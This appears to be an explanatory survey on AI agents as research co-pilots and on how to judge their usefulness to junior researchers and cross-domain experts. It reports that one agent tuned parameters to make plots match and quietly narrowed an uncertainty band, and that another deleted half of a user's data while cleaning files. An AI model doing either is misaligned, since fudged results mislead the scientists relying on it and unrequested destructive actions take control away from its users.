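# AI agents as co-pilots for scientists, and how to judge whether they help junior researchers

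## What a research co-pilot is, and what being useful means

A research co-pilot is an AI agent that does part of a scientific project while a scientist directs and corrects it. The agent may search the literature, write and run code, analyse data, make figures and draft the paper. Companies and academic groups have been releasing such systems since 2024. They seem to have most to offer people who lack some of the skills a project needs, whether students who are new to research or experienced scientists whose question requires another field's methods. Scientists disagree about whether the agents do help these people, partly because "agent", "co-pilot" and "useful" each have several meanings.

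*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) traces computer-assisted discovery back to programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as BACON, which followed rules that people had written out in full to look for simple numerical laws linking two variables. In the 1990s scientists began using machine learning, mostly in systems that each handled one narrow problem. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave researchers in every field a general system. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that produces text and code in reply to instructions.

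An AI agent is an LLM that plans and takes many steps with tools, such as searching, coding and running analyses, whereas an LLM on its own answers and stops. Ciuca (2026), in slides for an astronomy talk, summarizes this as a loop of planning, acting, observing and revising. Observing saves the scientist work because, if the code crashes, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again without the scientist having to relay errors and fixes.

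In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no accepted definition of an AI agent, even among the leading companies. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system works independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model controls how it does the task. The vagueness has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study in which some people misjudged when they had to take over, and hesitated to give any instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

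### One project from idea to paper

*Vibe physics* (2026), by the Harvard particle physicist Matthew Schwartz, gives an unusually full account of one such project. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, through a calculation he was confident he could do himself. Physicists use a single number to describe the shape of the debris from a collision between electrons and positrons. The standard approximations break down at one point in that number's distribution, and the project aimed to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, and he limited himself to giving text instructions, without editing the agent's files.

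Schwartz first had three different LLMs each propose a plan, then merged the proposals into one with 102 tasks in seven stages. The agent worked through the tasks in order and saved a summary of each to a file it could consult later. It reviewed the earlier papers on the problem, compiled an old Fortran program that simulates collisions, wrote scripts to analyse the output, and compared the simulation with the theory. Some factors of two were wrong at first, but the curves agreed after a few attempts. By the end of the third day, the agent had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

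When Schwartz read the draft, he found that the agent had been adjusting parameters to make plots match. It had also carried over a formula from a different physical system. The formula was wrong, and because it came near the beginning, everything later depended on it. Schwartz took hours to find this error, though one short instruction was enough to get the agent to fix it. He spent the rest of the two weeks on similar checks, and after more than 110 drafts he had a paper he stands behind.

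A research co-pilot took some assembling in December 2025, but is now available as a product. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an application that drafts a plan, requests permission before using new computing resources, submits the jobs and writes up the results, while a second agent checks for bad citations and figures that do not match their code.

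### Where the person comes in

Schwartz first gave the whole project to all the leading models of the day in a single request, and they all failed. The project succeeded when he supervised the same generation of models, so the difference lay in how he and the model worked together.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that how the user and agent divide the work is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They describe the same agent handling the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, with the user in five different roles. These range from an operator who does all the planning to an observer who can only watch the agent and switch it off. Most research uses fit one of three arrangements.

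A scientist can intervene at every step. For example, the scientist decides to look for a dataset, the agent finds some, the scientist picks one, and the agent writes the code to load it.

A scientist can also intervene at checkpoints. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a "co-pilot" mode in which the agent completes a stage, such as the literature review, then waits for the scientist to let it continue or send it back with notes.

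In autonomous mode, the scientist supplies a question and the agent produces a finished report without further human input.

Working turn by turn and working with checkpoints both count as using a co-pilot, because the scientist can change the research while it is going on. Autonomous mode does not count, even if someone carefully reads the report afterwards.

Other authors classify these systems differently. Feng and colleagues use "copilot" only for the lowest level of autonomy, where the agent stays in the background until called. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, use "co-pilot" when scientists help both to analyse results and to set the next objective, and "semi-pilot" when they comment on the analysis alone; both would be co-pilots on the definition above. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts Agent Laboratory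 at the level where AI carries out the work and humans verify it, together with The AI Scientist, a system designed to go from idea to finished paper by itself. The label on a study is therefore a poor guide to what the study tested, and readers have to look at what the person did and when.

In much of the published work, the person did little. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 representative systems by the main point at which human feedback enters, and the largest group, seven systems, takes feedback only on the finished product. The paper also reports a small test of whether an agent will ask for help on its own initiative. An agent running on the small model GPT-5-mini asked only one question across ten research tasks when it was given a tool for questioning the user and encouraged to use it. When it was required to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions,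 and its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.39 when it had no such tool. The "user" was an automatic message telling it to continue, so the drop reflects the harm from interruptions without any benefit from answers. Still, the single question across ten tasks suggests that someone other than the agent has to decide where the checkpoints go.

Checkpoints can also fail to provide real oversight. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which favours keeping humans in the work, discusses the objection that as systems improve, oversight may become nominal and a "co-scientist" may be autonomous in practice. A student who presses "continue" six times without reading is effectively using the system in autonomous mode. A higher level of autonomy does not mean better science, either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out six levels and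 notes that they describe how much humans intervene and do not by themselves measure scientific merit.

### The student and the visitor from another field

Schwartz was an expert working inside his own speciality, which makes him the easiest case. The harder question concerns two other people.

A junior researcher is a student or recent graduate who is still learning to choose questions and check results in their field. Junior researchers usually have time. The essay *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), on the blog Ergosphere, imagines a typical first project that would take the supervisor a month or two, but that the supervisor expects to take the student a year. Technical skill varies widely, and some students code better than their supervisors. Junior researchers lack the judgement to notice when a curve is too smooth or to suspect a bug when a result is too clean.

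A cross-domain expert is an experienced scientist whose question needs methods from another field. An example is an ecologist who wants to identify birds from thousands of hours of sound recordings but has never trained a machine-learning model. The ecologist has judgement about birds and about evidence in general, but lacks the technical skill and a sense of how the method tends to go wrong. Such experts rarely have a spare year to learn either.

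An agent offers both of them technical skill and speed. Whether they can benefit depends on how much time and skill it takes them to check its output. A draft takes roughly the same effort to produce whoever asks for it, but the effort of checking it depends on the researcher. Schwartz needed hours to find the wrong formula, even with decades of practice. He also had to tell the agent which of the field's standard cross-checks to run. It then did each in about five minutes, where he reckons a student who did not know how might have needed two weeks. He saved that time because he already knew what to ask for, whereas a junior researcher may not know that the check exists. The ecologist would notice an implausible result, such as a penguin in the Alps, but could easily miss that the test recordings had leaked into the training data.

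### Five meanings of "useful"

When someone calls a co-pilot useful, they may mean any of these:

1. The product looks better: clearer prose, tidier figures, a complete set of sections.
2. The task goes faster, from request to something one could hand in.
3. A correct result arrives sooner, with the checking and the repairs included in the time.
4. The researcher makes a better choice of what to do next, for example by dropping a hopeless line of work early.
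5. The researcher learns, and can later do more without the AI.

Schwartz reports that he had a draft in three days and a correct paper in two weeks. Only the longer figure measures how quickly he got the physics right. He rates the models low at choosing what to do next. He thinks they have plenty of ideas but lack "taste", the sense of which idea will lead somewhere.

The Ergosphere essay uses a thought experiment about learning. Two doctoral students, Alice and Bob, each publish one solid paper in their first year. Alice struggles through hers, while Bob has an agent summarise the reading, debug the code and write the text. Their records are identical and their weekly meetings sound the same, but without the agent Bob is back where he started. The example is hypothetical and proves nothing about real students, but it shows why counting papers is not enough to judge how much a student has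 learned. That requires measuring unaided performance, meaning what each student can do later without the AI.

A product can look better without providing any of the other four. At one point Schwartz asked for a plot with a band around the curve to show the uncertainty. The agent produced a good-looking one, but it had left out one source of uncertainty because it made the band too wide, and had then smoothed the curve. The plot was wrong, though it looked much like the corrected version that went into the paper. It saved no time, since someone had to discover the problem and have the work redone. As a guide to the next step it was worse than no plot, because it made the calculation look finished. A student who trusted it would have learned something false about the size of the uncertainty.

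That first plot is polished output, meaning text, a figure or an analysis that is fluent and looks complete, whether or not it is correct or valuable. Polish has some value, since scientists who write papers in a second language lose time, and sometimes a fair hearing, without it. But practical utility is a measured improvement in a researcher's results, time or learning over what they would have achieved otherwise. The two are easy to confuse in a study, too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity", which doesn't necessarily mean that human ability has improved.

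### Compared with what?

In that definition, "what they would have achieved otherwise" is the baseline, meaning what the same researcher would have done without the agent or with the tools already available. Without a baseline, we can't tell from "it took two weeks" whether the agent helped.

Schwartz estimates that the project, which took two weeks with the agent, would have taken him three to five months alone and without AI. By that estimate, the agent made the work roughly six to eleven times faster. He estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a second-year student, which makes working with the agent about 26 to 52 times faster. Both comparisons rest on one person's guesses about work that never happened, and the second leaves out the training the student would have received as a physicist.

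The user stories in Anthropic's announcement need the same scrutiny. A neuroscientist whose team could spend as long as two years on a review article now has about ten, many over 100 pages, though the team is still working with specialists to improve the agents that do the criticising. This is evidence only of speed and length. An epidemiologist reports doing analyses in about a tenth of the previous time and says his group validated the results independently, which is closer to evidence of reaching a correct result sooner. But nobody in either case did the same job with and without AI, and Anthropic sells the product.

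*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment with a much stricter comparison. Participants tried to reproduce the results of published papers, some attempts with a coding agent and some without, all in the same standardised computing environment. In the attempts without the agent, which served as the baseline, participants could use documentation and web forums but no generative AI, and had to add a tag to every Google search to suppress the AI summary.

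The right baseline depends on the question. A laboratory that wants to know whether AI helps can compare working with it to working without it. A student who already uses a chatbot all day needs to know whether an agent adds anything to the chatbot, or to twenty minutes with a postdoc. Comparisons between scientists who have adopted agents and scientists who haven't are unreliable, because early adopters may differ in skill or motivation.

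There is also the agent working alone. Emami and colleagues write the value of a human-agent team as

U(H, A) = CA(H, A) − CD(H, A)

where H is the humans and A the agents. CA, the collaboration advantage, is how far the team outperforms its best single member, and CD is the cost of working together, including the mental load on the humans. Checking belongs under CD. Suppose, on some agreed scale, that a student alone would score 50, the agent alone 60, and the two together 62, with the cost of collaboration worth 5. Then CA is 2 and U is −3: for the result by itself, it would have been better to leave the agent to it. Yet the student's own work has improved by 12 points, or 7 after costs. Emami and colleagues call this weaker benefit augmentation, and for someone deciding whether to give students an agent it may be the more relevant number. Neither number records whether the student learned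 anything.

Different kinds of evidence can show whether an agent is useful in different senses. Ratings by users and reviewers are quick to collect but the most easily swayed by polished output. Tests in which experts examine what agents produce on their own can establish whether the output is correct, but not whether it helps any researcher. Controlled experiments provide a baseline for comparison, most reliably when they are randomised controlled trials, which assign the AI to people or tasks by chance. Usage records and surveys cover many more scientists and show what they delegate to the agent and how much time they believe it saves. Case reports like Schwartz's each describe a single case, usually from an enthusiast, but they show in detail how the work was checked. Published papers and dissertations show what enters the research record once many people work with agents. Learning is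 the hardest to measure because it requires a study that lets people use the AI and then tests them without it.

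## The arguments for and against giving scientists AI agents

Supporters and critics of research co-pilots mostly agree that agents have made it easy to produce plausible research, but that finding out whether it is right still takes expertise. Supporters expect scientists to test more ideas and to work in fields where they lack training. Critics instead expect them to use up the saved time checking the results, or to skip the checking. The critics worry most about students, who learn to check research by doing the work that the agent now does.

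### Cheap first answers

Most research ideas fail, and a scientist who discovers the failure early wastes less on it. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), says he used to explore a new idea by putting together something clumsy or asking a student to run a short test, and went deeper only if the test showed promise. Now, according to him, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produces a first answer using a few days of computing time and almost no human effort.

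An early user of Claude Science says in The Scientist's *Early verdicts on Claude Science* that some of the AI's ideas lead nowhere, but that his team gets through the dead ends much faster. Li Chengping, who supervises doctoral students in Beijing, says in Beijing Daily's *Agents "Run" the Tasks?* (2026) that she used to have time for only one or two lines of research. She now has agents working on eight projects at once.

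Chen Xiaole, a pharmacy researcher, gives an example in Guangming Daily's *With AI, Will Human Research Ability Decline?* (2026). Isolating a single active peptide, a short chain of amino acids, used to take weeks or months. A Chinese team used AI to screen thousands of peptide sequences from marine products, found 96 strong candidates, and tested 20 of them. Screening software does much less than an agent, but it saves work in the same way, because the laboratory does less work on compounds that turn out to be inactive.

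If a bug in a quick test makes a bad idea look good, the scientist will probably find it when they investigate further. A bug that makes a good idea look hopeless is harder to catch, because the scientist drops the idea and never learns of the mistake. One precaution is to have the agent run the same test on a case where the answer is known. If its code cannot detect an effect that everyone agrees is there, a negative result on the new idea is little evidence against it.

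### Borrowed technical skill

The second argument in favour is that agents help experts in one field do work that requires skills from another. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay drawing on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, Matej Balog says that researchers can suddenly do things they could not do before. Many scientists need software that they have never learned to write, and universities offer few good careers to the people who could write it for them. *Towards a research renaissance* (Call, Sanchez-Lanier and colleagues, 2026) compares a scientist in this position to a musician who knows music theory and takes up a new instrument. The scientist's understanding carries over, and the agent helps with the unfamiliar technique.

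Schwartz, the physicist who supervised the particle-collision paper, has since worked in other fields. In *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, Zinner (2026) describes how Schwartz and Claude built a toolkit for exact calculations in physics, then looked for problems in other fields that it could solve. They found an equation that the ecologist Rampal Etienne had published in 2005. It tests the theory that chance alone explains the changing mix of tree species in a forest, but it had required too much computation to use at scale. Applied to tree counts from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, the calculation indicated that the mix changes 4.5 times faster than the theory allows. Schwartz is well placed to check the calculation, but an ecologist is better placed to judge whether the tree counts support the conclusion.

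That gap is the main objection to relying on AI for skills one lacks. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, point to evidence that people trust AI more when they use it outside their own expertise, where they are also least able to notice that a result is too good to be true.

Messeri and Crockett recommend interdisciplinary teams, citing evidence that they produce more trustworthy AI research in biology and medicine. But having an agent makes it tempting to do without collaborators from other fields, and Hook, in *The Waymo effect*, argues that AI is already making research less collaborative. An ecologist who recruits a machine-learning specialist gets both code and someone who may object that the question is badly posed. A sensible compromise is to let the agent write the code and ask the specialist for two hours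 of criticism, which is much easier to get than six months of collaboration.

### When checking costs more than doing

Checking an analysis can take longer than doing it, because the checker has to search for doubtful steps that the person who did the analysis already knows about. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating agent Co-Scientist, warns in the company's essay that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report. Catching such a claim may take a scientist with deep expertise.

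In *AI and the PI*, Giorgino (2026) writes from the perspective of a principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads a laboratory. Giorgino points out that a program can run and pass its tests while using the wrong population, making an invalid comparison or letting test data leak into the training data. The laboratory then owns code that nobody in it can explain or defend, and when a reviewer asks for another analysis, someone has to work out what the code does.

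Scientists need to watch an agent's actions as well as its results. In *The train has left the station*, Messing describes asking an agent to clean up some code and data files. The agent deleted half the data, which were eventually recovered. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, adds that someone who delegates an analysis needs to know which methods the agent used and which files it opened. Someone who delegates a literature review needs to check for conflicting evidence the agent overlooked.

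However, a scientist can often have a computer do much of the checking. Drawing on a decade of data science, Linacre (2026) argues in *Data Science in the Age of AI* that people can safely hand over larger tasks when they have stronger feedback on whether the agent is on the right track. The software researcher Martin Monperrus advises doctoral students to give the agent "a verifier, not a vibe". The verifier could be a test suite, a simulation or data held back from the analysis.

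How much this helps depends on what the check covers. Guangming Daily's *AI as a "Research Buddy"* (2026) describes a system of agents, built by the economist Zhu Chen, that supplies the full code with every study so that a researcher can rerun it on the original data and confirm the reported numbers. Rerunning the code catches invented results, but it doesn't catch a regression that answers the wrong question, because the numbers will still match. By contrast, a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Writing such a proof is a verifiable task, meaning one whose result a computer can score mechanically. Much of science consists of open-ended tasks, in which deciding what counts as a good answer is part of the work.

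Relying on generated code is riskiest for junior researchers. Giorgino argues that they have less expertise for spotting bad output, and that the agent takes away the work that would have built that expertise.

### A cost model with invented numbers

Whether an agent saves time depends on how fast a person works alone and how well that person catches errors. A small model shows how the two interact. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a researcher needs one analysis, and count the expected cost in hours:

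Expected cost = T + e[dR + (1 − d)C]

T is the time spent working and checking, e is the chance that the result contains a serious error, and d is the chance that the researcher catches such an error. R is the time needed to repair a caught error, here 5 hours. C is the time lost by acting on a missed error, for example by building a further experiment on a false result, here 60 hours. With the agent, T is 6 hours for everyone and e is 0.5.

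| Researcher | T | e | d | Expected cost (hours) | Chance of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, alone | 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 26.5 | 10% |
| Junior, with agent | 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30.5 | 40% |
| Specialist, alone | 12 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 2% |
| Specialist, with agent | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 14 | 10% |
| Cross-domain expert, alone | 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 49.75 | 15% |
| Cross-domain expert, with agent | 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 19.5 | 20% |

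When the junior works alone, an error adds an average of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 32.5 hours. Errors happen one time in five, so the expected total is 20 + 0.2 × 32.5 = 26.5 hours. With the agent, an error adds an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 60 = 49 hours and happens half the time, so the expected total is 6 + 0.5 × 49 = 30.5 hours. The junior hands in the analysis 14 hours sooner with the agent, but loses 4 hours on average once errors are included.

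The loss comes largely from d, the share of errors the student catches, falling from 0.5 to 0.2. The model assumes that a student finds it harder to catch the agent's errors than their own, since the student did not make the choices and, as Giorgino notes, may be reading code more sophisticated than they could have written. If the student caught half of the agent's errors, the total would be 22.25 hours and the agent would help. The agent breaks even at a d of about 0.35.

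The specialist roughly breaks even. The agent saves 6 hours of work, but the extra errors take up slightly more time than that, even though the specialist catches four out of five.

The cross-domain expert saves the most time, about 30 hours, because without the agent they would spend 40 hours struggling with an unfamiliar method and still get it wrong fairly often. With these numbers, the agent would save this person time even if they caught none of its errors, since their total would then be 36 hours. But this depends on C. If a missed error wasted more than about 100 hours, for instance by sending a field team to the wrong place for a season, an expert who caught none of the errors would do better alone.

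If a reliable mechanical check raises the junior's d to 0.9, the total time with the agent drops to 6 + 0.5 × (4.5 + 6) = 11.25 hours, and the chance of a missed error drops to 5 percent. The same check would reduce the total time for the junior working alone only to 22.1 hours. Circuit simulation is a real example of such a check. Wu Qunfang, an engineer in Nanjing, told Guangming Daily that students simulate filter circuits designed by AI and often find that they behave quite differently from the design on paper. The simulation exposes the flaw, so the students do not need to spot it by reading the circuit.

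Whether an agent helps also depends on how much time a missed error wastes. With no mechanical check, the junior researcher still saves time overall if that is less than about 47 hours. This fits the argument for using agents to get quick first answers when the scientist plans to redo anything promising. It also fits Giorgino's advice to automate most where errors are easy to detect and do little harm.

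Hours are only part of the result, since the last column of the table rises for all three researchers, including the one who saves 30 hours. The formula assumes that the researcher bears the consequences of every missed error, but in practice they may also fall on people who build on the published result. Hogg (2026), in *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, predicts that research by agents will lead scientists to distrust the literature, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula also treats T and d as separate, although more careful checking raises both, and it omits the value of a good idea that the researcher had time to try. Its three larger omissions are whether researchers know their own d, whether the laboratory can use results that arrive sooner and, most importantly, whether anyone learns.

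### Illusions of understanding

A junior researcher who knew that d was 0.2 would see that using the agent would take longer than working alone, and would either work alone or find a better check. But people tend to think they understand more than they do. A junior who believes that d is 0.5 would expect the work to take 22.25 hours with the agent and 26.5 hours alone, so they would use the agent and spend 30.5 hours.

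Psychologists call such mistakes illusions of understanding. The best known is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain something in more detail than they can. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of someone who is asked how a toilet works and is surprised to find it hard to explain. Messeri and Crockett review experiments in which outside help made the illusion worse. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. People who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who answered test questions with AI help.

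Messeri and Crockett add two illusions that can affect a whole field. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe the tool has no point of view or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers. A field with these illusions might publish more papers while understanding less, and its members might not notice that they had stopped asking certain questions.

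Messeri and Crockett argue that more capable and human-seeming AI systems may be more dangerous, because people trust them more readily. This is their reply to the usual argument that better models will make fewer errors. They are surely right that accuracy alone does not give the user understanding. Still, fewer errors would mean less harm. In the model above, the junior gains from the agent once e falls below about 0.42, even if d does not improve.

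Heck (2026) argues instead, in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, that every scientific explanation is incomplete, so scientists should treat all of them as provisional and use methods that expose what they have not understood. One is preregistration, in which researchers write down their prediction and their analysis before seeing the data. Another is formal modelling, which forces them to state an explanation precisely enough that it could be shown to be wrong. Both would work with an agent. For example, a student who writes down what a plot should look like before the agent draws it can notice if the result is different.

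*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* accepts that some illusions of understanding are inevitable but argues that people create avoidable ones when they hand their thinking to an LLM. The physicist Zhang Tao, who developed an agent that runs quantum experiments, describes one such illusion in Beijing Daily, in which researchers see a complete result from the AI and assume they understand the principle behind it.

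Messeri and Crockett published in March 2024, before most of today's agents existed, and the experiments they cite involved search engines, test questions and similar tasks. We can only infer how the results apply to a scientist who spends weeks directing an agent. Someone who argues with an agent for two weeks may end up understanding a good deal. Messeri and Crockett also think the risk may be low for work that people could have done themselves given enough time, which is true of the specialist's work but not that of the other two researchers.

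### Faster ideas and the same laboratory

Google DeepMind's essay argues that even if the output is right and the researcher understands it, the project may not finish much sooner. Agents produce many hypotheses cheaply, but testing them remains slow and expensive in most sciences. Cells take time to grow, and chemical reactions take time to complete.

A hypothetical project takes 10 weeks of reading, planning and analysis, and 20 weeks of growing and measuring cells. An agent that did the first part ten times faster would shorten the project from 30 weeks to 21. Even if the agent did that part instantly, it would save only a third of the time. The queue for the microscope would also get longer if every group in the building had ten times as many hypotheses to test.

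In materials science, a predictive AI system, rather than an agent, has already produced far more candidate materials than scientists have tested. Guangming Daily reports that Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed 380,000 as stable, but that experiments have confirmed fewer than 0.2 percent. Li Guojie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, concludes that AI produces many plausible hypotheses, most of which cannot be verified, and that laboratories waste resources on low-priority ones. The 0.2 percent figure is weak evidence of how many of the crystals are real, since nobody has tried to make most of them.

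Supporters can answer that an agent may help a laboratory choose better hypotheses to test, which matters more when tests are slow. If one hypothesis in ten is true and each test takes 20 weeks, a group that tests them one after another waits 200 weeks on average for a success. Raising the proportion to one in five cuts the wait to 100 weeks without making the tests any faster. Google DeepMind's essay gives a hopeful example. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, chose two candidates himself, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's worked in live human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to compare the judgement of a person and an agent, and Google DeepMind makes the agent. But selection is the right thing to measure, because producing more candidates does not help a group that is already short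 of laboratory time. Surveys would be needed to show whether the backlog of untested hypotheses is really growing.

Google DeepMind also proposes to ease the bottleneck by opening public laboratories to outside researchers and building automated ones. It concedes in the essay that automated laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suited only to some fields.

Mathematics and computer science largely avoid the problem, because a computer can do much of the testing. Even there, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. The same can happen in an ordinary research group, where a supervisor whose five students each bring three times as many drafts has no more time to read them. Giorgino warns that raising output targets can leave a lab head with more work to validate and less information to validate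 it with.

### What the tedious work teaches

*AI agents in research: when productivity comes at the cost of apprenticeship*, a comment published in Nature in May 2026, states the remaining objection in its title. Giorgino explains that a research project has two outputs, the paper and a researcher with better judgement. The cost model includes only the paper.

Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* lists what an apprenticeship in research is supposed to teach, including how to recognise a good question, choose a method for it and tell which result needs more work. Few supervisors teach these skills directly, and students mostly pick them up while doing other things.

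In Guangming Daily, Ye Tao, an engineer who combines data from several sensors, gives the example of a student who finds that the clocks of a camera and a motion sensor disagree. The student ought to ask where the error comes from, how much difference 3 milliseconds makes compared with a few tens of microseconds, and whether to fix the problem in hardware or compensate for it in software. A student who gets a solution from an AI can skip asking why it works, and so will not know when it would fail. Luo Tao, who works on dams and concrete, sees a similar loss when students ask an LLM for a research topic. They come back with well-worded "innovations" that mostly rearrange existing work, while the valuable questions in the field tend to come from an odd crack or a strange reading on site.

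The Ergosphere essay argues that nobody can separate the dull parts of research from the instructive ones in advance, because a student may realise only three years later which afternoon of debugging taught something fundamental. If that is right, nobody can list the chores that are safe to automate. The argument rests on experience and on the long tradition of setting physics students exercises, and it probably goes too far. Formatting references teaches almost nothing, and the essay allows using an LLM to look up a plotting command. The argument is much stronger for debugging and for choosing methods.

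Call and colleagues give the fullest reply. In fields such as genomics, students have often spent months or years learning to program before they could work on a real question, and some drop out first. With an agent, they can start from the question and learn each technique when they need it. Call and colleagues compare this to the calculator, which reduced the need for arithmetic by hand and expanded what people could discover. They acknowledge that verifying AI output requires expertise these students don't yet have, and propose that a mentor teach them to treat that output as a hypothesis to test.

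Mentoring might well work, but it takes up supervisors' time, which is already scarce. The supervisor also needs to see how the student thinks, which weekly meetings did not reveal with Alice and Bob. A mentor would have to ask how the student reached a result as well as what it was, for example by having students report which approaches they rejected and why, as Giorgino recommends. Li has changed her group's literature meetings for this reason. Her students told her that AI could prepare both the slides and the script for a presentation, so the group now reads papers together and each student says what is doubtful and what new question it raises. Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in encouraging the use of agents, suggests that training may need structured periods without them, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided.

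Monperrus argues more strongly for agents. He thinks that writing routine analysis code quickly and reviewing literature by hand are losing their value, and that students should focus on choosing problems, designing experiments and knowing what a real refutation looks like. Giorgino agrees that these skills of judgement are becoming more valuable, but he thinks people acquire them partly by doing the work themselves and finding out which tasks are harder than they look and which attractive directions fail. They disagree about whether someone can learn to judge analyses without having done many. Controlled experiments on learning can answer part of that question.

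The cost model suggests that expertise matters most on open-ended tasks. If a mechanical check catches 90 percent of errors, a task done with the agent would take the junior, the specialist and the cross-domain expert 11.25 hours each, so expertise makes no difference. Open-ended tasks have no such check, and only a person who knows the field can judge the result. The Ergosphere essay makes this point against the claim that better models will solve the problem. It argues that a stronger agent can take on harder problems, but someone still has to know what the answer should look like.

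The people who supervise AI agents today usually trained before agents existed. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that the current gains from AI come mainly from such people and may not outlast them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* suggests that we may now be at "peak oversight", because later generations may have to supervise work they never learned to do. A companion commentary, Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026), replies that developers could build AI that supports learning instead of replacing it, but argues that governments would have to take part.

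Another concern is whether laboratories will keep training students. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) warns that universities may replace expensive doctoral places with much cheaper spending on agents. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo modelled the relationship between master and apprentice and found two opposing effects, according to Kellogg Insight (2026). An apprentice partly compensates the master for training by doing simple, useful work, so the more of that work AI takes over, the less reason the master has to take anyone on. But AI can also make advanced apprentices more productive, which gives the master more reason to train them. Rayo describes the outcome as a race between these two effects.

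## How users and scientists rate agents' papers and ideas

The quickest way to find out whether an agent helps scientists is to ask them. Developers have asked users how much they like an agent, reviewers how good its papers are, and experts how promising its ideas look. These ratings often conflict. Users may call an agent useful even though they would reject the paper it wrote, and reviewers may prefer an AI's ideas to a human's before the ideas are tested but not after.

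### Agent Laboratory's co-pilot study

Schmidgall and colleagues ran one of the first studies of a research co-pilot when they released Agent Laboratory in January 2025. They used o1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every step except the literature review. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the scores are a poor guide to today's agents, but the differences between them are still informative.

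The user gives the system a research idea in machine learning, and a team of agents works through seven steps. A "PhD student" agent searches for papers, summarises the relevant ones and agrees on a plan with a "postdoc" agent. Other agents write code to prepare the data and run the experiments. The student and postdoc agents then discuss what the results mean, and the system drafts and revises a paper. In co-pilot mode, the user can intervene after each step, for example to ask for a missing paper or another technique.

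Each participating researcher produced two papers this way, a "custom" paper on any machine-learning question they liked and a "preselected" paper on a question they picked from a set of five, such as whether language models show human-like cognitive biases. They then rated the tool and scored their own papers on a form modelled on the review form for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Outside researchers also scored the papers.

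| Average rating | Custom topic | Preselected topic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the tool for research (out of 5) | 3.75 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| Likelihood of using it again (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.75 | 3.5 | 3.63 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.0 |
| Quality of the experiments, according to the user (out of 5) | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.38 |
| Overall score for the paper from the user (out of 10) | 4.25 | 4.0 | 4.13 |
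| Overall score for the paper from outside reviewers (out of 10) | 4.25 | 4.5 | 4.38 |

Every average for a single kind of topic is a multiple of 0.25, as it would be with four raters. If there were only four, a one-point change in one rater's score would shift an average by 0.25, and no difference between the two kinds of topic exceeds 0.5, the equivalent of two such changes.

The users liked the tool better than the papers. On the ten-point scale, 4 means "borderline reject", and the average accepted NeurIPS paper scored about 5.9. Yet users found the tool moderately useful and leaned towards using it again. They could reasonably hold both opinions, because Schmidgall and colleagues intend the papers as a starting point for the researcher's own work. But the usefulness of a starting point depends on what the researcher does with it, and the users gave their ratings before building on the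 papers.

For comparison, Schmidgall and colleagues had the system write 15 papers in autonomous mode, one on each of the five set questions with each of three models. Ten volunteer doctoral students reviewed three papers each and gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 10. Outside reviewers scored the co-pilot papers about 0.6 points higher. The largest gains were in technical quality and soundness, while the scores for significance and contribution hardly changed, which suggests that human direction improved the quality of the work more than its importance.

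The autonomous averages combine papers from all three models, but the co-pilot papers came from o1-mini. When the comparison includes only o1-mini's autonomous papers, the co-pilot papers' gain in technical quality falls from 0.75 to 0.45 on a four-point scale, while their gain in soundness rises from 0.48 to 0.68. Their gain in overall score stays the same, and they still score about the same as the autonomous papers on significance and contribution.

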